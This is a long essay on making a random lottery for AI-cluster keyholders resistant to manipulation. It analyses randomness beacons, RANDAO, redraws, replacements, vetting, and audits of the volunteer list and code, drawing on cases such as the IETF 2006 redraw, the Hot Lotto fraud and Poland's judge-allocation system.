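drand's signatures depend on an elliptic curve, and the security of that cryptography is less certain than it seemed a few months ago. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported on December 2 that AI companies had told the US government about discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been part of a briefing, told people to assume the problem affects anything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, an older system (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The computer scientist Steven Bellovin says in CircleID's *What the NSA’s New Cryptographic Advisory Means for Internet Security* that the actual risk is still unknown.

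Anyone who could calculate drand's private key from its public key could predict every number but not choose one, just as a threshold of corrupt operators could. That is a good reason to combine drand with something physical, such as lottery balls.

### Randomness from photons

The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, starts from quantum measurements whose results nobody should be able to predict, even with perfect knowledge of the equipment. One use NIST suggests for it is selecting jury candidates. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how the work is split among three parties.

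1. The university publishes the statistical test it will use and asks NIST for data.
2. NIST creates pairs of entangled photons, whose properties are linked, and sends them to two stations about 110 meters apart. Each station measures its photon in a randomly chosen way. The experiment makes 15 million such attempts in about a minute.
3. NIST publishes a hash of the results and passes the data to the university, which checks how strongly the two sets of measurements are correlated.
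4. The university commits to using drand's next number, waits for it, and uses it to turn the raw data into 512 nearly perfect random bits.

The correlations are too strong for the results to have been fixed in advance, unless signals between the stations could travel faster than light. This also assumes that the stations choose their measurements independently of the photon equipment and that the recording devices report the results accurately. The parties include hashes of each other's records in their own, so none can later alter its own records unnoticed.

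No single party has complete control over the output. To predict or choose it, NIST or the university would probably need enough drand operators to help it learn the last ingredient in advance. NIST and the university are not fully independent of each other, since several of the researchers have positions at both.

In its first 40 days, the beacon completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Most of the failures came from software errors during data collection. A few failures are harmless for most users, but an insider could block an unwanted result and pass it off as an ordinary failure. The beacon can also take about seven hours to answer a request while its detectors are being serviced, so a keyholder lottery would need a clear rule about delays.

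### What one chance to withhold is worth

In a commit-and-reveal scheme, each participant chooses a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are in, the participants reveal their numbers and combine them into a seed. One honest participant is enough to make the seed unpredictable at the start. But the last person to reveal can see everyone else's numbers, calculate the result and refuse to reveal their own.

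Suppose that person works for the organizer and the rules say to leave out any number that nobody reveals. The organizer then has two possible results to choose from. If each has an independent chance q of producing the panel it wants, and it can choose among m results, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If the organizer has a 5.7% chance (q) of success with a single result, being able to withhold one number raises that chance to 1 − 0.943², or about 11.1%. If it controls the last four numbers, it can reveal or withhold each one, which gives 2^4 = 16 possible results and raises the chance to 61%.

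| Last numbers under the organizer's control | Results to choose from | Chance of approval (40% of pool in favor) | Chance of a blocking group (20% of pool on its side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 37.6% | 45.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 84.9% | 91.0% |

The same figures apply to any choice the organizer can make after it knows the random number. A stock price with two reasonable readings gives the organizer as much influence as one chance to withhold, and four disputed names give it as much as control of the last four numbers.

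### Ethereum's RANDAO

Ethereum, a large blockchain, has a built-in source of randomness called RANDAO with this weakness. Every 12 seconds, Ethereum assigns one participant, called a validator, to add a block of transactions. A validator's chance of being assigned depends on how much money it has deposited, called its stake. Each new block adds the hash of its validator's signature to the running random value. The validator can't choose that signature, but it can skip its turn and leave the value unchanged. After every 32 turns, called an epoch, Ethereum uses the value to assign validators to future turns.

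Someone who controls the last k turns of an epoch can choose among 2^k results. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how much a validator could increase its share of turns this way with the best possible strategy. With 5% of the total stake, it could get 5.048% of the turns; with 10%, 10.19%; and with 20%, 20.68%.

These gains are small because a validator loses the rewards for every block it skips. They are theoretical maximums and don't show that anyone has manipulated RANDAO. Ethereum validators rarely miss their turns.

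A keyholder lottery would be a more tempting target, since an organizer that wants control of an AI cluster would hardly care about losing a few block rewards. Suppose the organizer has 20% of the stake and has named an epoch in advance, without knowing which turns it will get. Its chance of an approving panel would rise from 5.7% to about 7.4%, averaged over the number of final turns it might control. This is a gain of nearly 30%, compared with 3.4% for a validator trying to win more turns. The organizer could increase its chance further by manipulating earlier epochs to win more of the final turns.

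Buying 20% of the stake would cost around $16 billion, since Ethereum's validators have deposited about $80 billion in total. Bribery could be much cheaper. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents PayToBias, a program that lets a validator auction its influence over the random value. The validator reveals its contributions for the final turns, outsiders bid for the results they want, and the validator then has a reason to produce the result with the highest total bid. An organizer could bid without owning any stake.

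The newest analysis, *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026), suggests that the incentive to cheat also depends on the profits validators make by choosing and ordering transactions. In its model, manipulation becomes more attractive if some of the profit from a skipped block passes to the next one, or if several blocks in a row are worth more together than separately. Longer epochs reduce the gains, and high enough fines for skipping turns near the end of an epoch can make honest behavior the best strategy.

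A fine designed to offset trading profits might not deter someone who wanted to decide which AI models get built. RANDAO therefore seems a poor choice for a keyholder lottery unless another method stops participants from withholding their contributions to the random number.

### Making the last person decide blind

A delay function can do this. It is a calculation that takes a long time even on the fastest computers. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. Once someone has finished it, anyone can quickly check the answer. Boneh, Bonneau, Bünz and Fisch set out the idea in their 2018 paper *Verifiable delay functions*.

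The organizer could put the final RANDAO value through a delay function that takes an hour to compute. The last validator has about 12 seconds to add a block or skip its turn, so it would have to decide long before it could know which keyholders either choice would produce. To cheat, it would need a mathematical shortcut or a computer about 300 times faster than the designers assumed. It wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation, so the security of the draw would depend on a guess about the best hardware and algorithms in the world.

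*Commit-Reveal²* (2025) instead has the participants reveal their numbers in a random order. This makes it harder to plan to go last, although somebody still has to. drand avoids the problem by letting the other operators finish a round if one goes missing. Its documentation cites a talk in which Joseph Bonneau, one of the inventors of delay functions, argued that nobody can improve on drand without them.

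For twelve keyholders, it is probably most practical to use drand for the list of panels and lottery balls for the final choice. The organizer would freeze the pool and the software, then use a drand round it had named in advance to generate 1,000 panels. The public would have a few days to inspect the list before officials drew three digits in front of witnesses. If corrupt drand operators gave the organizer the first seed early, it could try different lists, but even the best of 1,000 lists would give it only about an 8% chance of an approving panel. To guarantee one, it would also have to rig the balls.

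## Refusals, replacements and redraws

An organizer that can run a fair draw more than once can still get the panel it wants. Secretly drawing r times and keeping the best result gives it the same advantage as choosing among r random numbers. If a single draw succeeds with probability q, the organizer's overall chance is again

1 − (1 − q)^r.

| Number of draws | Chance of approval (40% of pool in favor) | Chance of a blocking group (20% of pool on its side) |
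|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| 10 | 44.6% | 52.9% |
| 20 | 69.3% | 77.8% |

Ten draws give the organizer about a 45% chance of approval, slightly more than it would get by raising support in the pool from 40% to 60%. Raising support that much in a pool of 1,000 would mean deleting 333 opponents from the list, whereas extra draws leave the list unchanged.

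Secret redraws don't work if the organizer has named the seed in advance, because everyone can calculate the one correct result. The organizer then needs a public reason to draw again, such as a mistake in the list. One such redraw nearly doubles its chance of getting a favorable panel, to 11.1%. Redrawing is even more effective for removing a particular person. If the panel includes someone the organizer fears, a redraw from a pool of 200 has a 94% chance of removing her.

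### The engineers' rerun of 2006

The IETF, the internet standards body, had to decide in 2006 whether to redraw its nominating committee. The committee's chair, Andrew Lange (2006), had drawn the ten voting members from a numbered list of 69 volunteers, using the number of shares traded in twelve companies on August 15 as the random input.

On August 30 Lange cancelled the result and explained why in *NomCom 2006/07: Selection Process Reset*. Some volunteers were missing from the secretariat's records although they had attended enough meetings to qualify. The list came out late because Lange gave the secretariat time to check and his message with the list then got stuck in a queue. It also included a member of the Internet Architecture Board, a leadership body whose members may not serve on the committee. That person was not drawn, but an extra name on the list can change who else gets a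 seat. Lange removed the name and announced a new draw based on August 31 trading in the same companies.

He could instead have kept the first result, or deleted the name and repeated the calculation with the old trading figures. The second option would have made Jani Hautakorpi the first person selected rather than Derek Atkins.

An engineer pointed out in *RE: Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006) that none of the three options ruled out manipulation. Because the list was late, someone could have added the ineligible name after seeing the trading figures, to change the result. Keeping the first result might have rewarded that. Deleting the name would have let the person in charge choose between two known results, and a rerun gave that person another try. An organizer with a 5.7% chance of success per draw would have a 16% chance if it could try all three options.

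Brian Carpenter (2006), then the IETF's chair, had told Lange that a reset was the only way to be sure the selection was unbiased. John Klensin (2006) disagreed. He argued that a second draw would be unbiased if someone had decided on it before anyone knew the first result. Once a person can look at the result and say "never mind", that choice introduces statistical bias, whether or not it does any harm. He imagined drawing two committees at the start. Someone could look at both and pick one, or look at one and decide whether to swap it for the other. An organizer whose only goal is to get eight supporters onto the committee has the same 11.1% chance of success under either procedure.

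Other critics thought the IETF already had the right remedy. If the lottery picks an ineligible person, the next name on the list takes the seat, which is why the software prints about 16 names for ten places. Ned Freed (2006) pointed out that the IETF's own guidelines covered this case, and called the decision to ignore them "a serious blunder". John Leslie (2006) added that restarting the draw makes it no more random and inevitably raises the suspicion that somebody disliked the result. Phillip Hallam-Baker feared that the IETF's leaders could use the precedent to keep troublesome people off future committees, and argued in a later message that the process depends on the official in charge having no discretion.

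The best argument for the rerun was that the list came out late, rather than that it included an ineligible name. Jeffrey Hutzelman (2006) noted that nobody could challenge the list before the trading figures appeared. He had considered asking for a new draw for that reason before the ineligible name came to light. Another defender thought the rule about skipping ineligible people was irrelevant because the list had come out at the same time as the results, which "allows for mischief in many ways".

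That seems right, because skipping a name is safe only if the list was final before the seed appeared. But Klensin was also right that a redraw after the result adds its own bias. Any postponement should have come before the markets closed on August 15, when nobody knew whom a delay would help.

Lange's second draw, from the remaining 68 names, stood. It replaced eight of the ten members, and only John Drake and Juergen Quittek were selected again. Richard Shockey, who was selected in the first draw, had complained that Lange didn't consult the community. He wrote on August 31 that people should respect the decision anyway, and then lost his seat in the new draw. The new committee finished its work, and Lange (2007) announced its choices for the Internet Architecture Board the following March. Dawkins (2007), in *IAB and IESG Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, cited the delay from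 the reset as one reason to start the process earlier.

A keyholder lottery could avoid this dilemma with two rules. First, if the final list isn't public by its deadline, the draw automatically moves to a later random number that the organizer named in advance. Second, once the number has appeared, the result stands, and the organizer skips anyone who turns out to be ineligible. An organizer could still delay the draw by missing the deadline, but it would gain little because it wouldn't know either result.

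### Scores that don't depend on the rest of the list

The blog post *ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006) suggested a different repair. A computer would combine the seed with each volunteer's email address to give that person a score, and the ten highest scores would win. Removing an ineligible person would then change nobody else's score, so a disputed name would affect one seat instead of the whole committee. Someone left off the list by mistake could also get a score later, after proving they were eligible.

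Late additions would be dangerous in a keyholder lottery because people can easily create new email addresses. With 12 seats and 200 volunteers, each new address has about a 6% chance of a winning score. An ally who could register after the seed appeared would need about 17 addresses, on average, to get a winning score. The organizer would therefore have to fix each person's identifier before the draw and reject latecomers, even those with a good excuse. The method also ignores quotas, so it suits a lottery without them.

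### Who gets an empty seat

Even a draw that nobody disputes can leave seats to fill. Eastlake describes how the IETF selected its 2022/23 committee from 267 volunteers. One of the first ten people drawn didn't confirm in time that they would serve. The 11th person declined, the 12th was ineligible because two members already had the same sponsor, and the 13th declined, so the 14th took the seat.

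The simplest rule is to go to the next name on the randomly ordered list, as the IETF did. This gives the organizer no say in who the replacement is, but it can break a quota. If the only keyholder under 30 declines, the next person may well be 60.

A substitute with the same traits keeps the quotas intact. However, the pool might not contain anyone who matches on every trait, so the organizer has to decide which traits must match. There may also be only one eligible substitute. In the earlier example with three reserved seats and four technical volunteers, if one of the three selected declines, the fourth is certain to get a key.

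Drawing a whole new panel after a refusal is much worse, because any selected person can then force a redraw by declining. In a pool with 40% support, only about 0.2% of panels contain no supporters, so after almost any unfavorable draw the organizer could ask a supporter on the panel to decline, and repeat this until it got the result it wanted. That would take about 17 draws on average, and a pool of 200 has 80 supporters who could decline.

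The organizer could also leave the seat empty. The Irish Citizens' Assembly did this in 2017, when members left late in its discussions of abortion. Its *Selection of members* explains that newcomers would have missed too much material, so only 95 members were due to attend the April meeting. Empty keyholder seats make approval harder. If 3 of the 12 seats are empty and the threshold stays at 8, any 2 of the remaining 9 keyholders can block a job, and the chance of an approving panel falls from 5.7% to 0.4%.

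If the organizer instead picks the replacements itself, it can fill each vacancy with a supporter. Suppose three people drawn from the same pool decline for their own reasons. The organizer then needs only five supporters among the other nine, and its chance of approval rises to 27%.

### The Irish replacements of 2018

Replacements caused a scandal at the same Irish assembly a year later. Its polling firm, RED C, was supposed to recruit strangers by knocking on doors and interviewing them face to face. Some members had left after the assembly finished its work on climate change, so RED C looked for replacements over Christmas 2017 and in early January. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reports that one recruiter found people through friends and family and signed them up by phone.

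The assembly's staff discovered this when they checked the new members who attended the meeting of January 13 and 14 and found that one had joined by telephone. According to The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly chair has ‘full confidence’ in recruitment process*, RED C then audited its work and found the same problem with seven of the 13 people recruited for that session. The assembly removed all seven, and RED C suspended the recruiter and apologized.

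The assembly's chair, Mary Laffoy, was satisfied that the incident had not affected its work. But the seven, out of 99 citizens present, had already voted on how Ireland should hold referendums. The Journal's *Seven people who took part in the last Citizens' Assembly* reports that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined, apparently because those votes were close.

One employee had filled more than half of the vacant seats with people from their own circle, and the check came only after those people had taken part. There is no sign that the recruiter wanted to influence the votes, and finding strangers at Christmas is harder than asking around. A keyholder lottery should run the same check on replacements before any of them receives a key.

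### Declining in favor of a known successor

Under the next-name rule, a selected person can know who will replace her if she declines. When the IETF published its first draw in 2006, it included six extra positions, so everyone could see that Russ White was next in line. In 2015, member Jean-Michel Combes couldn't serve, and the chair announced in the IETF's *Nomcom 2015* that he would run the same program with the same seeds and ask the 11th person.

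Declining then amounts to handing the seat to the next person on the list. If a panel has seven supporters of the organizer's plan and that person is an eighth, the organizer needs to persuade only one of the five opponents to step down. It can offer her money or a job that conflicts with the role. Her refusal would look ordinary, and the replacement would follow the rules. According to Eastlake, some people at the IETF consider this a problem and others don't. It seems a much bigger problem when the seat comes with control over an AI cluster.

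His 2024 draft offered an optional solution based on a hash chain:

1. Before announcing the public sources of randomness, the administrator picks a secret random number R, for instance by rolling a 20-sided die several times. The administrator hashes R, hashes the result, and repeats this about 20 times.
2. The administrator publishes only the last hash in the chain. This value and the public lottery results together determine the first draw.
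3. When someone declines, the administrator publishes the hash just before the last one. Anyone can hash it once and check that the result matches the value already published.
4. A computer combines this new value with the original lottery results and uses them to draw a replacement from everyone still available.
5. If another replacement is needed later, the administrator reveals the next value back in the chain.

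Nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards, so a selected person can't calculate the next value or know who would get her seat. The administrator can't choose a convenient value either, because it had to set the chain before the public numbers existed. By Eastlake's count, the 2022/23 selection would have needed three of these extra draws. He recommends leaving time for at least five.

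The chain doesn't apply to people excluded under the rules, such as the 12th person in 2022. The administrator still replaces them with the next name, since an excluded person hasn't chosen to give up the seat. People who decline or can't be reached don't return to the pool if they change their minds.

The chain has a serious weakness in a keyholder lottery. It guards against the people selected, but the greater danger is the administrator, who knows R. Once the public numbers appear, the administrator can calculate who would replace each person who declines, in any order. It can't change the successors, but it can decide whom to persuade, or tell a friendly member when to leave.

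The rules could set a deadline for accepting a seat, then fill all the vacancies using the first number published after the deadline by a randomness beacon such as drand. As long as the beacon was secure, neither the members nor the organizer could know the successors while there was still time to decline.

Quotas can be built into the same step. The software would choose at random, with equal chances, among all permitted panels that include everyone who has accepted and no one who has left. MaxEntropy's method of counting panels should work for this with little change. A rare trait could still make a successor predictable. Sometimes no permitted panel would remain, and the organizer would need its published rule for loosening quotas here too.

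### Choosing alternates before anyone leaves

Citizens' assemblies often have no time for a second draw, because people tend to drop out at the last minute. Some organizers therefore invite an entire duplicate panel to the first day, and others seat extra people from groups in which they expect dropouts.

Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at dropouts from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. A panel that meets its quotas when it is drawn may therefore fall short of them by the first meeting.

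Their method chooses a set of alternates, A, from the unselected volunteers. If K is the original panel and D is the group that drops out, the best A minimizes

Σ Pr(D) × min dev((K without D) plus R), summed over every possible D.

Here R is the group of alternates who fill the empty seats. It can include anyone in A, but no more people than dropped out. The function dev adds up how far the final panel misses each quota, as a fraction of that quota's upper limit. The formula assumes that the organizer will make the best use of its alternates once it sees who is missing.

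A panel of 40 has about a trillion possible groups of dropouts, too many to check. The researchers use past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulate 300 sets of dropouts, and use optimization software to find the alternates that work best across those sets.

They tested the method in detail on three US assemblies. When they assumed that the estimated dropout rates were correct, the method needed only half as many alternates as panel members to do as well as an organizer who could choose from the entire pool after seeing who had left. It also did better than the usual approach of scaling down the panel's quotas. With the actual dropouts, the full method seemed to do best in one assembly, but a version that assumed equal dropout rates for everyone did better in the other two. Poor estimates are a likely reason, and only one person dropped out in one of those two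 assemblies.

The method's main drawback for a keyholder lottery is that it doesn't choose alternates at random. Assos and colleagues warn that it may favor people who are unlikely to drop out, and that a predictable route onto the panel could make the whole lottery easier to manipulate. They suggest finding many sets of alternates that work almost equally well and drawing lots among them. In the worst case, though, only one set is best, and making the choice more random means accepting worse replacements.

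*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* describes a way to choose a panel that should still be balanced after some people leave, without using alternates. The method allows for errors in the estimated dropout rates and for people leaving together, perhaps because of bad weather. Its algorithm repeats two steps. One adjusts each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the panel closer to its targets, and the other finds the most damaging dropouts within a set margin of error. After many rounds, the algorithm averages the selection chances and uses the averages to draw the panel. The organizer can set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for every volunteer.

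The researchers tried this on data from six Australian assemblies with target sizes between 41 and 52. In five of them, the panels were closer to the target size, on average, than panels from an adapted version of the method of Assos and colleagues. For the assembly with a target of 52, for example, the new method's panels averaged 52.0 members and the adapted method's averaged 54.5. In all six assemblies, the adapted method also gave some volunteers no chance of a seat and others a certain seat. However, keeping the volunteers' chances more equal led to larger quota misses. Moving from nearly equal chances to no limits on those chances shrank the worst quota miss by 30% to 80% of that quota's upper limit. The researchers simulated people leaving independently, because their full method for finding the worst joint dropouts was impractical to run.

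A panel of uncertain size suits an assembly better than a set of keyholders. Suppose the threshold stays at 8 and 40% of the pool favors the plan. If 14 people end up with keys, the chance that at least 8 of them support it is 15%. If only 10 do, the chance is 1.2%. An organizer could influence the outcome just by making it easier or harder to turn up.

Keyholders don't have to start work on a fixed day, so the organizer can fill all twelve seats before issuing any keys. To cover later departures, it could draw twelve alternates by lot and train them alongside the keyholders. When a seat became vacant, the organizer would use a new beacon number to pick the alternate who filled it. Replacements would be ready quickly, but nobody would know in advance which keyholder each alternate would replace.

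### Vetting as a veto

A security check after the draw lets the organizer, or whoever performs the check, veto individual keyholders. Suppose the checker can exclude a few people, v in total, without a serious challenge, and the next names on a random list replace them. If the checker excludes only opponents of its plan, it can keep every supporter among the first 12 + v names, and it succeeds if there are at least eight supporters among them. The last column of the table shows what happens if the organizer also chooses the replacements.

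| People excluded | Chance of approval with random replacements | Chance of approval with replacements the organizer picks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 21.3% | 56.2% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 91.7% |

These figures assume that 40% of the pool favors the plan and that the organizer knows everyone's opinion. The organizer may well have a good idea of those opinions by then, because a security interview can cover a person's politics, finances and friends. The check itself therefore supplies the information needed to abuse it.

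Fixing the grounds for exclusion before the draw and publishing the reason for each exclusion would make it much harder for an organizer to invent a reason to remove someone. Eastlake's draft recommends announcing who has been excluded under the rules and why. The rules for a keyholder lottery could bar people who work for an AI company or own shares in one, and disallow vague grounds such as "unsuitability".

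The organizer could still enforce a real rule selectively. Suppose a quarter of the pool has a problem that technically fits the published grounds for exclusion, such as a small shareholding or an incomplete form. The organizer excludes every opponent who has one, each for a true and published reason, and overlooks the same problem in supporters. Among the people who pass, the share of supporters rises from 40% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75), or 47%, and the chance of an approving panel rises from 5.7% to about 14%.

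Publishing reasons exposes unjustified exclusions, but it doesn't reveal people the organizer should have excluded and didn't. Catching those cases requires a second reviewer who examines everyone without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. This reviewer could see private evidence that the organizer can't publish. An excluded person also needs time to object before her key goes to a replacement. The IETF's rules in 2006 gave members at least a week to challenge a selection and required the chair to offer a resolution within 48 hours.

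The timing of vetting can limit the veto further. Vetting the whole pool before the draw would keep the organizer from reacting to the result, but security checks on hundreds of volunteers would be slow and intrusive. The organizer could instead draw 30 finalists, vet them all, and then use a new random number to choose 12 from those who passed. If it excluded three opponents during vetting, its chance of an approving panel would be about 11%, compared with 21% if it could exclude three people after the final draw. Finalists who passed but weren't chosen could serve as alternates.

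## Auditing the list, the code and the seed

An organizer can announce sound rules for a draw and then break them in private. To check, outsiders need to know whether the list of volunteers was genuine, whether the announced program ran on it, and whether that program used the announced seed.

| Question | Evidence that settles it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Was the list genuine? | A commitment published before the draw, each volunteer's proof of being on the list, and checks that the people listed are real | Volunteers for their own entries, auditors for the rest |
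| Did the announced program run? | A rerun with the same list and seed that produces the same panel | Anyone, if the list is public; otherwise auditors who can see it |
| Was the announced seed used? | The number as its source published it, and an earlier announcement naming that source | Anyone |

The seed is the easiest to check because lottery results and beacon numbers are public. The list is the hardest because no calculation can show that a volunteer exists, and the organizer has good reason to keep the names secret.

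### Committing to a secret list

Publishing code numbers instead of names would spare volunteers some pressure, but some could still be identified if the list also shows the traits that count toward quotas. Two sexes, six age bands, ten regions and four levels of education make 480 combinations. If 200 volunteers were spread among them at random, with each combination equally likely, about two thirds would be the only person with their combination, and a neighbor or colleague might recognize them.

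With a hash tree, the organizer can commit to the whole list without showing any of it:

1. The organizer writes an entry for each volunteer with their name, their traits and a long random number, and hashes it.
2. It arranges the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair together, then does the same with the results until only one hash, the root, is left.
3. Before the seed appears, it publishes the root and the number of entries.
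4. It sends each volunteer their own entry and the few other hashes they need to recalculate the root. If the result matches the published root, their entry is on the list.

In a pool of 200, each volunteer needs eight of these other hashes. Even a pool of a million would take only 20.

Each entry includes a random number because one of the hashes a volunteer receives belongs to the next entry on the list. Without the random number, she could test whether that hash matched the details of someone she knew. Entries also include a name, because if they contained only traits, the organizer could send the same entry to two women with the same traits. Both would find it on the list, and the organizer could give the spare place to someone else.

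The organizer must also publish the root somewhere everyone can see, such as an official gazette, or it could show different lists to different people. Volunteers need a signed receipt when they register. Without one, a volunteer missing from the list can't prove that she applied.

### Invented volunteers

A hash tree offers no protection against invented volunteers, because nobody is waiting for their proofs and nobody will complain. Auditors have to look for them. If a share f of the entries is false and the auditors check n entries at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is

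1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of the entries are false, the chance that 60 random checks find at least one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The next table assumes that 40% of the real volunteers favor the organizer's plan and that every false entry belongs to a supporter.

| Share of false entries | Chance of a panel that approves the plan | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | – |
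| 1% | 6.3% | 299 |
| 5% | 8.7% | 59 |
| 1 in 6 | 19.4% | 17 |

Fraud large enough to help the organizer much is therefore fairly easy to find. The formula slightly understates the auditors' chances in a small pool. If 10 of 200 entries were false, 60 checks would find at least one of them about 97% of the time. The auditors could also simply check everybody in a pool that small, which seems a modest expense for a lottery that hands out keys to an AI cluster.

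Auditors need to contact the people who decline as well as the twelve who receive keys, because an organizer could invent volunteers and report that they declined. Suppose the rules reserve three seats for technical people and require at least 30 technical volunteers. An organizer with four technical friends could invent the other 26. Whenever the draw picked an invented person, the organizer would report a refusal and move on, until three of its friends had the seats.

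The auditors should choose their sample with a random number generated after the organizer publishes the root, so that the organizer can't predict which entries they will check. The organizer then reveals those entries, and the auditors contact each person. Some real volunteers won't answer, so the rules should say in advance when an entry counts as false, perhaps after three failed visits. Otherwise the organizer could claim that any invented volunteer was just away.

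Planted volunteers are harder to catch than invented ones because they are real people. The seven people whom a recruiter improperly signed up for the Irish Citizens' Assembly would have answered the door and confirmed their names. The organizer should therefore also commit to the list of addresses that received invitations, and the auditors should check that each person in the sample lives at one of them. This check still wouldn't catch a recruiter's friend who was invited by chance and then coached.

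Neither the organizer nor a firm it pays can credibly do this work. Groups that distrust each other could do it instead, but each should check a full sample of its own. Suppose 5% of entries are false and three groups split 60 checks evenly. If only one group is honest, its 20 checks have just a 64% chance of finding a false entry.

### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

Auditors are a privacy risk because they see names. Zero-knowledge proofs would reduce how much they need to see. An organizer could prove that the list behind the published root contains, say, 104 women, that every panel in a published-list lottery meets the quotas, or that the announced panel follows from the secret list and the public seed. Anyone could check the proof without learning any name or trait.

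These proofs cover only the data in the list, so an invented volunteer would pass if her entry was in order. To prevent this, the office that keeps the population register could sign a digital credential for each resident. The organizer could then prove that every entry carries a valid signature and that no resident appears twice. But this would mean trusting the register office instead, which could still invent residents. The signatures also wouldn't show that the people on the list had agreed to take part. For a pool of 200, home visits seem simpler.

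### The lottery machine that passed its audit

In the Hot Lotto fraud, Eddie Tipton, security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, rigged lottery computers in the United States for years. The association supplied random-number generators to lotteries, and 37 states and territories used them, according to Fortune's *Lottery probe expands* (2015). Tipton installed hidden code that let him predict the winning numbers on certain days. Schneier's *Hacking Lottery Machines* (2016) emphasizes that the generator apparently produced predictable numbers on only three days of the year, and that someone had altered it after its security audit. A tester who chose a date at random would have had less than a 1% chance of picking one of those days.

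Tipton was caught through a winning ticket bought in Iowa in 2010. Lawyers later tried to collect the jackpot without naming the buyer, and the lottery refused to pay. Investigators eventually released security video from the store that sold the ticket, and people who knew Tipton recognized him. A jury convicted him in July 2015.

Investigators found the code only after that. Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016) explains that the program Tipton used in Iowa deleted itself, but investigators could examine a computer behind a suspicious 2007 jackpot in Wisconsin, which had gone to a longtime friend of Tipton and his brother. Tipton pleaded guilty to the wider scheme and, in August 2017, began a sentence of up to 25 years for what The Gazette (2017) calls the largest lottery fraud in US history.

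More than eight years passed between the Wisconsin draw and the discovery of how he had rigged it. Keyholders chosen by a rigged machine could approve a lot of computing jobs in that time.

### Rerunning the draw

In a code audit, experts read a program's source code, the text its programmers wrote, and look for mistakes and hidden instructions. But computers run a translated version of that text, and an auditor who approves the text doesn't know whether the translation matches it. Two people who translate the same source code usually get slightly different files, for example because each file records when it was made. Reproducible builds remove these differences, so everyone who translates the approved text gets exactly the same file, and a single hash is enough to show whether the organizer's file matches it.

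Even so, the organizer could show the auditors the right file and run a different one on the day of the draw. Tipton was in a good position to do that, since he was responsible for building and programming the machines.

An independent rerun avoids this problem. Anyone with the list can run the announced program with the same seed on their own computer and compare results, without having to trust the organizer's machine. Such a check would have defeated Tipton's trick, but it wasn't possible because his machines produced their own random numbers, which nobody else could recalculate.

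Rerunning the same program repeats its mistakes. The error that made a computer treat Hartford's residents as dead would have had the same effect on every machine that ran the program. At least one team should therefore write its own program from the published rules, without looking at the organizer's code.

A secret list limits who can do the rerun. In a published-list lottery, anyone can check that the three digits drawn match the winning panel, but only people who can see the volunteers' traits can check how the software made the panels. A lottery without quotas can let each volunteer check their own result by giving seats to the twelve with the highest scores and letting volunteers calculate their own scores from the seed. If the organizer publishes the twelfth-highest score, any volunteer who beat it but didn't get a seat can prove that something went wrong.

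Checkers also need time. Eastlake recommends giving anyone about a week after the draw to repeat the calculation, and setting a fixed deadline for complaints that the organizer used the wrong inputs or didn't follow the algorithm. In a keyholder lottery, nobody should receive a key before that deadline. If a complaint succeeds, the organizer should correct the error and rerun the calculation with the original seed, since a new seed would give someone a second draw.

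Complaints about missing names have to come before the seed appears. If auditors find invented volunteers after a draw without quotas, the organizer can skip them and take the next names, and the result is still a fair draw among the real volunteers. But if the organizer wrongly deleted someone, no later correction can restore her chance of being drawn without disturbing the result for others. Eastlake would automatically reject anyone who complains after the deadline about being left off the list. This is harsh, but it gives volunteers a strong reason to check their proofs on time.

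### Poland's lottery for judges

Since January 2018, Poland's Ministry of Justice has used a program called the System of Random Allocation of Cases to assign court cases to judges. Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) mentions media reports that the program had repeatedly picked the same judge for politically sensitive trials of the same person. Nobody outside the ministry could find out whether this was chance.

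The foundation, then called ePaństwo, went to court to obtain the algorithm. It lost in September 2018 and appealed, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *ePaństwo Foundation v. Ministry of Justice of Poland* (2022). Another group asked for the source code and lost in court that December. According to Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*, the judges in that case considered the code a technical tool that revealed nothing about public affairs. They also feared that disclosure would help outsiders interfere with the draw, and thought professional bodies such as the Supreme Audit Office should do the checking.

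DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as public information* quotes the Supreme Audit Office's finding that, at least until the audit ended, defects and missing functions had kept the project from achieving its purpose, the random and even allocation of cases.

In April 2021, after four years of litigation, the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry published 46 pages of text and diagrams. Jan Żankowski, an engineer who reviewed them for the foundation, thought a programmer could write a working version from them, but they still gave no way to check any draw. He argued that people could fully trust the system only if the ministry also published the inputs, such as the list of judges, and took its randomness from an outside source such as a lottery. Otherwise the ministry could run a subtly altered program or repeat a draw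 until it liked the result. He also wondered who controlled a setting labeled "Exclude from the draw".

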